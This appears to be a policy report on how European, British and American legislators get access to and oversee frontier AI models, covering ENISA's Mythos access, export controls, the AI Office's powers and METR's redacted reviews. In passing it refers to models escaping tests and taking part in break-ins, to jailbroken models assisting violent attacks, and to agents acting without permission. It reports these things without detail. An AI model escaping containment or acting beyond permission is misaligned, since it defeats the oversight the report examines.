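Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people safe in Europe as well as the United States, and to stop anyone using the model as a geopolitical weapon. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg pointed to Glasswing and the flaws its members had found. Greenberg added that Anthropic was working with the US government on a framework to make access more predictable for customers and governments. He does not seem to have said when ENISA would get the model. Van Sparrentak told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

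Her frustration is understandable, but the choice of witness was not obviously a snub, since Greenberg could probably explain how the model worked better than Heck could. A committee that wants answers on both policy and technology should ask for two witnesses.

The date was also unlucky, because Anthropic had not yet read the records of its own incidents. Greenberg was still the right sort of person to ask whether the company could contain its models during tests.

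Parliament couldn't withdraw Anthropic's access badges over the substitution, because the company had accepted an invitation and sent a representative. Withdrawing badges also doesn't reliably make companies attend. The year after Parliament took away Amazon's badges, the company missed another hearing on conditions in its warehouses, its third since 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon accused of snubbing European Parliament again*.

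Sioli gave MEPs more information, describing the Commission's new action plan on cyber security and AI. The plan included a blueprint for organising access to advanced models, which would also cover how to choose trusted users. If the blueprint works, ENISA will not have to renegotiate the basic arrangements for each new model.

### What ENISA received

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in June, and was "now testing it" (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The confirmation came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 101 days after Bloomberg reported the offer.

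Much of the arrangement is still private. The table's answers about versions and permitted use come from Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and its answer about safeguards comes from The Next Web.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which version does ENISA have? | Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 |
| What may ENISA use it for? | Defence only |
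| Which safeguards are switched on? | Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said |
| How much can Anthropic see of EU systems? | The two sides were negotiating this in June; they have not published the result |
| What has ENISA found? | It does not appear to have published any results |

The answer about safeguards would help outsiders interpret any results. If ENISA, unlike AISI, has to test the model with its filters on, it could still find flaws in European software but would learn less about what an attacker could do with a stolen or unfiltered copy.

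The "defence only" term allows organisations to look for flaws in their own systems, which is what ENISA wanted the model for. But it might rule out some of the attack simulations that AISI runs, depending on how the agreement defines defence.

The EU had not received Mythos 5.1, but neither had AISI, according to Techzine's source, so Anthropic was apparently not singling out the EU.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI model. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because Astra was already on the market, whereas Mythos 5 had never been generally available, so ENISA needed more of a special arrangement to test it.

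The Commission is also building a secure testing platform with its Joint Research Centre and plans to finish it by the end of 2026. ENISA started testing Mythos 5 before the platform was finished, so the lack of a permanent platform cannot fully explain the delay.

### Why Anthropic made the offer

Neither side has explained what led to the agreement. The Next Web noted that the Commission had not said whether pressure made any difference, and Anthropic declined to comment to Techzine. The possible causes all fall within the four weeks before the offer, so the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered.

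Anthropic's own plan to widen access best explains the date. The company announced the expansion of Glasswing one day after the ENISA news, and said it had prepared the expansion over several weeks with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Arranging access for 150 organisations takes longer than a weekend, so Anthropic must have started before the Commission's officials flew to San Francisco. Techzine reported that NATO also got access, and the EU has no power to demand a model on NATO's behalf, so Anthropic evidently had its own reasons for admitting large Western public bodies.

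ENISA might not have been among them without European pressure. Bloomberg reported, according to Techzine, that Anthropic proposed the access after EU lobbying. The Commission had been asking since April and made its request in person just before it got a positive answer. Anthropic was probably going to expand the programme around then anyway, but the persistent requests probably improved ENISA's chances of being included.

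The US government's position probably mattered more than anything that happened in Brussels. In early May it opposed wider access, but by 2 June Anthropic said it had worked with the government on the expansion. If the government had kept objecting, MEPs probably could not have changed the outcome, however many were involved. The June restrictions are clearer evidence of this, because they ended the prospect of access even though the EU kept requesting it.

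The Commission's coming powers gave Anthropic another reason to cooperate. From 2 August the AI Office would be able to demand access to models, and Regnier had publicly said that it would do so for Mythos if needed. A company that expects such a demand in two months may prefer to offer access first and negotiate the terms. But Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, which doesn't enforce the AI Act, so the AI Office could still have demanded access for itself. ENISA got the model 39 days after the powers took effect. The timing is consistent with the powers helping to finish the negotiations, but there is no sign that the Commission used them, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement".

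Competition from OpenAI is a plausible cause because Osborne was writing to the governments and institutions that Anthropic would also want as customers, and every story about his offer mentioned that Anthropic hadn't made one. Anthropic followed three weeks later. But if competition were the main cause, Anthropic would have had good reason to move quickly over the summer and to include its latest version in September. It did neither, though American restrictions account for some of the delay.

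The best evidence that Parliament influenced the decision is that the thirty MEPs asked for access for ENISA in particular, and ENISA got it. Anthropic could have chosen another body, since OpenAI had offered its model to the AI Office. But ENISA was also the natural choice for Anthropic, because Glasswing was a programme for defenders and ENISA, unlike the AI Office, couldn't fine the company for what it found. The match would be stronger evidence of Parliament's influence if the MEPs had asked for something Anthropic had less reason to prefer.

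Parliament may have helped indirectly by making the lack of access embarrassing. Anthropic's absence on 6 May gave journalists a simple story about a company that would not talk to Europe, and Commission officials could mention the angry MEPs in their own meetings. Such influence would leave no public record. The hearing of 14 July could not have caused the offer, which was already six weeks old. It could have hastened the final agreement, but the Commission had already promised two weeks before the hearing to intensify the talks.

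The MEPs have a stronger claim to credit for the action plan. They had asked Virkkunen for a plan in their letter, and in a debate on 19 May four groups, including the two largest, called for a strategy on AI-powered cyber threats. She promised in that debate to produce a list of actions within weeks, and the Commission had launched its plan by the July hearing. Her officials may already have been drafting it in May, but announcing it to a chamber that was asking for one made it harder to drop or delay.

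An MEP could clear up part of the access issue with a written question asking the Commission who first suggested ENISA to Anthropic and on what date.

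## Why leverage over foreign developers is limited

ENISA got Mythos 5 only after Anthropic agreed to provide it and the US government stopped objecting. British and European legislators who want something from an American developer usually need the company's agreement, and sometimes the US government's. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This slightly overstates the problem, since British law can apply to a foreign company that does business in Britain, but it is difficult to make the company comply.

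### Where a summons stops

A country can pass laws about what people do abroad, but it can't send officials to enforce them there without the other country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927, and the rule applies to parliaments as well as police. The Serjeant at Arms can serve an order on someone in a London hotel but not in San Francisco, where American officials have no duty to help.

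Courts can get evidence from abroad in ways that parliaments mostly can't. An American federal judge, for example, can order someone in the United States to provide evidence for "a foreign or international tribunal". A select committee probably isn't a tribunal, because it writes reports and doesn't decide cases.

A committee can summon staff from a foreign developer's local office, but they often do not control the documents the committee wants. The British arm of an American developer is normally a separate company. Byrne's committee could order its managers to attend and to produce any papers they control. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, would be an obvious person to summon. But the test logs and the unredacted METR report presumably belong to the parent company in California, and White could say that she had no authority to release them.

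Google DeepMind is the exception. Its headquarters are in London and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, lives there, so the Commons could summon him. This gives MPs a somewhat perverse incentive to be toughest on the developer that stayed in Britain.

A committee can summon anyone who is in the country, including a foreign executive on a visit. A UK parliamentary committee used this power on Ted Kramer when he brought Facebook's emails to London. But an executive who expects a summons can stay away.

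Congress also has limited leverage over DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, China. This limit matters less in Washington because most of the companies Congress wants to question are American.

### The Zuckerberg refusals

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Damian Collins, who was already running the Commons inquiry into disinformation, asked Mark Zuckerberg to give evidence in person. Facebook instead sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. He testified for more than four hours in April, and the committee complained that he had not fully answered almost 40 questions.

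On 1 May Collins warned that if Zuckerberg still refused, the committee would summon him the next time he entered the country. Facebook replied that he had no plans to come.

Three weeks later Zuckerberg flew to Brussels to meet the leaders of the European Parliament, which had no power to summon him. They asked all their questions first, which let him choose what to answer, and he spent less than half an hour answering. Still, his choice of parliament suggests that he cared more about the size of the market and its rules than about a parliament's formal powers. The EU's new data-protection law, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, took effect three days after the meeting.

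Collins then recruited other parliaments. On 27 November 2018, members of nine parliaments, including those of Argentina, Canada, France and Singapore, met in London as the International Grand Committee on Disinformation. They left an empty chair with a name card for Zuckerberg. Facebook sent Richard Allan, a vice-president whom the Commons could not have compelled to attend either, because he sat in the House of Lords.

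Canada's House of Commons ethics committee went further. It hosted the group's second meeting in May 2019 and summoned Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. Neither came, and Facebook sent two policy staff instead. The Canadian members then voted for an open-ended summons, which officials could serve if either executive set foot in Canada.

Zuckerberg does not appear to have testified to either country's committee since, but in April 2019 he met privately with three Irish members of the joint committee at Facebook's Dublin office. He evidently objected less to meeting legislators than to a public session he didn't control.

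The joint committee had no legal powers of its own, and each member's parliament had powers only within its own borders. The committee's main practical advantage was that members could compare what Facebook had told each country. AI developers also deal separately with many governments, so a similar committee on AI might catch inconsistencies that no single parliament would notice. Congress took no part in the London meeting, but a committee that included members of Congress would be much stronger, because witnesses would know that a subpoena could follow.

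### Markets, contracts and data centres

Countries can also threaten to cut off a company's access to their customers, but the threat works only if complying costs the company less than leaving. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with inexpensive changes that included clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training.

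Canada had less success with Meta that year. It passed a law that made large platforms pay publishers for news, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Meta was presumably less worried about the cost of paying Canadian publishers than about other countries copying the law. A British demand for compulsory pre-release testing could provoke the same worry, because a developer that accepted it would expect many other governments to want their own tests.

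Fines also do little against a company with nothing to lose in the country. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 under online-safety law, and 4chan refused to pay. The frontier developers are easier to penalise than 4chan because they have offices, staff and paying customers in Britain.

Ministers can use public contracts to impose duties that no statute contains. A department could buy a model on condition that the developer reports security incidents within a day, and a court could enforce the contract. But the contract would cover only what the department had bought, and a threat to stop buying works only if the developer believes it. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Two months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported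 that the White House was developing guidance to let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models. If the US government found it hard to do without Anthropic, a British department is unlikely to sway the company by threatening to stop buying.

A data centre is a physical asset that a country can regulate and its owner can't easily move. But a data centre that serves British customers won't necessarily hold the logs of a test run in California. The British government has also been competing with other countries to attract data centres, by creating special zones where planning permission and power are easier to get, so threatening to obstruct one would contradict its own policy.

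Four companies came to Byrne's hearing in October to protect their reputations, although none had to attend. Seven weeks later, Anthropic withheld the unredacted METR report despite the same reputational pressure. A company that wants to look responsible has good reason to attend a hearing, but less reason to hand over a document that might make it look worse.

### The AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act is the strongest lever any foreign government has over American developers, because they want access to the EU market. The Act gives regulators legal powers over any company that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, so the developer's own staff do not have to travel there.

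These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. But until 2 August 2026, the AI Office had no power to punish a developer that ignored it.

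| Article | What the AI Office can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must give its reasons and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | The documents are not enough, or it is investigating a serious risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary; an order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
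| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer can respond to preliminary findings first, and can challenge the fine in court |

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. The AI Office can fine a developer for withholding information, supplying false information or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the main rules. A developer could therefore face a large fine in the EU for a refusal that would carry no penalty in the UK.

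There is no public sign that the AI Office has fined a developer, restricted a model or formally demanded access to one since August. It may have sent information requests privately, and four months is not long for a new regulator. The Commission mentioned its coming powers during the Mythos negotiations but secured access for ENISA by agreement.

Meta would be an obvious early candidate for an information request. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. The other three companies at Byrne's hearing had agreed to sign the code. The act still applies to Meta, which disclosed its own break-in three days after the enforcement powers took effect.

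The powers have a large gap because a developer can keep a model out of Europe. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it offered the model only to American organisations, so the AI Office would struggle to demand access to it under a law that covers models on the EU market. The act also largely exempts a company's research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could use this exemption to argue that the internal model behind most of the July break-in was outside the AI Office's authority, even though Hugging Face has staff in Paris.

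The process may also be slow. The Commission opened its first formal case under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 against the social network X, and fined it €120 million two years later. If a case against an AI developer took as long, several generations of models would be released before it ended, though the fine could still persuade other developers to answer the next request.

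The American government responded to that fine within three weeks by barring Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners from entering the United States. The AI Office will therefore have to consider Washington's likely reaction as well as the developer's. A quiet request for documents is much less likely to cause a dispute than a fine or a recall, and it may also be more useful to legislators worried about cyber risk.

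### AISI's access by consent

Britain chose to make testing voluntary. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, ministers announced that leading developers would let the new institute test their models before release, but by the following spring Politico was reporting that the institute could not get access to some models. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was concerned about this, and Rowe's *MPs on AI* described the refusals as contrary to the summit's agreement.

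The science committee published its response on 28 May 2024. Its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name any company that withheld a model from testing, according to the committee's notice on WiredGov. He also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Parliament dissolved for a general election two days later.

Access then improved. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told an MP in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models. He did not say how many of them it had tested before release, or how many others it had asked to test.

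Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the Financial Times' report that Anthropic had given comparable American bodies access, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

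The main claim is no longer in much doubt. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged the lack of access, and quoted Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". But this was probably not the first such case. Google had admitted a year earlier that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, and the science committee had heard of other cases in 2024. The Financial Times may have meant that no developer had previously made such a deliberate decision.

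The British government did not criticise Anthropic. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. This fell far short of the public naming that Clark's committee had recommended.

The Next Web collected differing reactions from outsiders. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, leaving the testing to the Americans would make it worse as well as less independent. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make testing compulsory, because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought the US government increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, British testing of American models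 could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

Events soon supported McBride's assessment. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, an administration official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

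This concern is reasonable, since a model that can find flaws in American software is dangerous in the wrong hands. It is less clear why the concern applied to AISI, which belongs to a close ally and had already tested such models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. The White House had asked only to test models first, but that can be enough to exclude a second tester. If a developer releases a model soon after the American tests finish, AISI has no time to test it before release.

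The administration then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. AISI and the companies appeared before Byrne's committee two days later. By 1 December AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so at least OpenAI was still cooperating closely.

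The reversal counts against McBride's most pessimistic prediction, that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". But AISI's access depended on a decision in Washington that changed within weeks, and British legislators had no formal say in either version. A British law on testing would give AISI a right to see models, but an American developer might then face a British order to share a model and an American request not to. The developer would probably follow the American request or keep the model out of Britain.

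### The restriction of 12 June 2026

The US government had already shown that it could compel a developer to restrict access to its models. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access" to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. He used US export controls, which cover technology given to foreigners inside the United States as well as goods sent abroad. The order therefore applied to foreign employees of American companies, including Anthropic's own.

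The five Democratic senators who complained about the restriction in August described its effects in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The order was aimed at foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone in the world, including American customers.

The Commerce Department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and removed the remaining controls four days later. The senators wrote that officials had first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow way to bypass the models' safeguards. Security specialists argued in an open letter against the controls that other models could do much the same things (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

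No foreign government could have done what Lutnick did with one letter. The EU's AI Office would have had to evaluate the models, establish a serious concern and consider Anthropic's response, and even then it could have removed them only from the European market. Anthropic could hardly refuse Lutnick because its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing are in the United States, where breaking export controls can be a crime.

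Foreign leaders could do little to help. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, met Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian while the suspension was in force, as a photograph in RUSI's commentary shows. Even if Amodei had agreed to everything Macron wanted, he would not have been allowed to restore French users' access. In July a British parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove Britain's access to important technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026).

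The episode also made informal requests more persuasive. Thirteen days after Lutnick's letter, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch, though Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". Quartz (2026) reported that the company initially gave the model only to government-vetted partners. A White House official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". That was formally true, but OpenAI agreed to the request just after seeing what could happen to a company's models.

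The executive branch held this power, not Congress. Members of Congress had to write letters to find out why Lutnick had acted, just as foreign legislators might have done. An order to stop can also take a model offline without revealing to legislators what the developer knows about it.

### Congress and the companies' foreign correspondence

Congress has used its power over American companies to investigate their dealings with foreign regulators. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, began sending subpoenas to technology companies about this in February 2025. He argues that European and British rules on online content end up restricting what Americans can say. On 5 November 2025 he subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for information about the company's contacts with foreign governments over compliance with such rules (Bloomberg Government, *Key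 House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules*, 2025).

In March 2026 House Judiciary Committee Chairman Jordan reminded ten companies that the subpoenas were still in force and covered new communications. The committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) lists OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI among them, but not Anthropic. The companies had already produced thousands of documents, including their correspondence with the European Commission and national governments.

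Jordan's subpoenas concern speech rather than hacking, but they go to the same companies that the AI Office supervises, and his committee describes the Commission as one of the "foreign censors" whose messages it wants. If the AI Office asks OpenAI how its models escaped from a test, it has to consider that Congress might obtain both the question and the answer. Secrecy rules bind the AI Office's staff but don't stop an American committee from demanding the company's copy of the exchange.

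A House committee can compel a company to hand over its correspondence with the European Commission, while the European Parliament can only ask for it. An MEP who wants to know how hard the Commission has pressed an American company may therefore learn more from the reports of Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee than from the Commission.

European officials have reportedly started using an encrypted app with self-deleting messages to protect themselves. The House Judiciary Committee quoted a report that Prabhat Agarwal, who leads enforcement of the Digital Services Act, had told other regulators that colleagues were doing this. This would be understandable but unfortunate, because European legislators would also be unable to read the deleted messages. Jordan responded by reminding the companies that they had to preserve their copies of such messages.

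A subpoena may be convenient for a company that wants to complain about European regulators, because the company can truthfully say it had to hand over the documents. The committee says its subpoenas let companies disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments". These subpoenas will expire with the current Congress in January unless the committee's next chair reissues them.

### Chinese open-weight models

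The levers described so far work only if a developer controls its model and wants something from the country applying them. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights may meet neither condition. Anyone can download the files from a hosting site, run them on rented computers and remove the safeguards. The company may have no contract or office in the country and nobody there whom legislators can summon, and once the weights are published, it is too late to stop the release.

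Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows that a regulator may be able to restrict a foreign developer's app but have little other leverage. In January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked the company what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The same authority had got OpenAI to change its product two years earlier, but it got no useful answers from DeepSeek, and Italians could still download the model's weights.

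The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models. It exempts developers who publish a model under a free licence from some documentation requirements, unless the model is among the most capable. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a Chinese developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a business that builds the model into a product sold there can become legally responsible for the model. So can a company that retrains a model using more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. These rules give regulators a company to question, but they do not affect a criminal who downloads the model and sells nothing.

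Open weights make oversight easier in one respect, because a tester doesn't need anyone's permission. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported in September 2025 that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. AISI could do the same for any model with published weights, with no White House request to delay it. But attackers would already have the model, and its developer would not be obliged to fix what AISI found.

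The review that the White House planned in August covered only closed models, so it did not address this problem. It also excluded the open models that Meta and Nvidia were developing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), although Washington has power over those companies.

Strict treatment of closed American models could make the problem worse. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap, easily adopted Chinese models to spread through the British economy. The five senators had a similar worry and pointed out that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June restriction. That is weak evidence, since a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model during its break-in is better evidence.

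Legislators still have reason to oversee American developers, whose models remain the most capable and whose tests led to the summer's break-ins. But a committee worried about Chinese open-weight models should probably call different witnesses. Hosting sites and cloud companies can describe what they know about who uses the models and how they themselves respond to abuse. Officials from the committee's own government can explain how quickly their departments install patches, which will matter regardless of who made the model.

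## What secrecy and lack of expertise keep from legislators

A committee can call the right witness and still learn very little. Some of what the witness knows may be classified or a company's trade secret. Even if the witness answers everything frankly, members may be unable to judge the answers. These barriers need different remedies, because a member with a security clearance may still be unable to follow the mathematics, and expert advisers need clearances of their own to attend classified sessions.

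### Who may attend a classified briefing

In the United States, classification applies to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. OpenAI can't classify its own test results, although an agency can classify what it has concluded from them.

Members of Congress can see classified material without a security clearance because they are elected, but they still need a reason to see particular material. House members also take an oath not to disclose it. Staff need clearances, and both chambers limit the number per member's office. Classified briefings usually take place in a room built to prevent eavesdropping. Everyone leaves their phone at the door, and notes on classified material generally stay inside.

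After a classified briefing, those who attended can discuss only the unclassified parts. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings. But the House or Senate can discipline a member who reveals classified information, and a staff member who disclosed it to a journalist could lose their clearance and face prosecution.

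In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide said the subjects included critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Neither the aide nor the companies disclosed what anyone said about these subjects. OpenAI said its briefing was one of several it had held with congressional committees that week.

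Briefing staff made sense because they draft most of the questions. But if they learned something classified, their chairman couldn't use it in a public letter or at an open hearing. Staff can reduce this problem by asking the company, before the briefing ends, which parts it would be willing to repeat in public.

Another briefing that week covered jailbroken models, which people have manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. Members saw how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing, and talked to reporters immediately afterwards. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". This session did much more than the classified ones to create public pressure for regulation, though it didn't show how often people misuse models this way.

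### The intelligence committees

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee with secure offices and staff who hold security clearances. The law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including those of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Each chamber has a procedure for releasing classified information over the president's objection, but neither appears to have used it to overrule a president.

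It is debatable whether the duty to inform legislators applies when an AI company volunteers a discovery to the NSA. The question matters because the agency may be doing more than receiving information. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or his sources.

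If he is right, this helps answer the question five Democratic senators asked in August about who evaluates models and decides to restrict them. One of the five, Mark Warner, was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody had told his committee or whether he knew part of the answer and wanted officials to give it publicly.

Britain's equivalent is the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which has nine members drawn from the two Houses. Parliament appoints them, but only from people the Prime Minister has nominated. The committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. Its members can see secret material, but the Official Secrets Act forbids them to disclose it.

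The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee sends its reports to the Prime Minister, who can remove passages on national-security grounds after consulting the committee. Asterisks mark the gaps in the published version. The Prime Minister also has some control over timing. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019, and the public first saw it nine months later, after a general election.

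Oversight of AI security is split between committees. Byrne's committee scrutinises AISI but has no general right to secret intelligence. The ISC can question the NCSC in private, but AISI isn't an intelligence agency. An MP who wanted to know what AISI had told the NCSC about an unreleased model might find that neither committee could see the whole exchange. The government and the ISC could fix this without a new law by changing their written agreement on which other parts of government the ISC may examine.

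### METR's redacted evidence

Legislatures can have committees cleared to see classified information, but they have no equivalent for companies' confidential information. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it saw much that legislators and the public cannot. Faster research leaves less time to prepare defences against each new model.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the METR team spent 11 weeks on the work, reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it.

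METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, which would help a committee decide what to request. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

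The missing evidence matters because the published evidence is imprecise. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public analysis, based on a score that combines many benchmarks, gives a figure of 1.9. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica points out that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Someone with only the public data could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had almost tripled its pace. METR settled on about two partly because of what it saw in private, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than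 would be ideal".

Anthropic's August report shows what a public version can leave out. The company publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the private one.

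In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A legislator who read only the public report in August would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR also studied the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies presumably find it easier to be open about how they supervise their models than about how they build them quickly.

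Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves more weight than an ordinary trade-secret claim. If the details would help other developers make faster progress, publishing them would increase the risk that METR was measuring, perhaps at companies with weaker safeguards. Strict publication rules could also discourage developers from letting evaluators in or looking for problems. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged that strict rules could have this effect and has suggested that companies could share sensitive findings with governments or trusted intermediaries instead of publishing them.

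But a company that cared only about its lead over OpenAI would give the same reason, and outsiders can't distinguish the two motives. In his reply to the company, Byrne wrote that its reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more forgiving. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if there would be no report without them. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought members should see the full version.

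### The withheld cryptographic findings

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects messages and payments on the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not shared by the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

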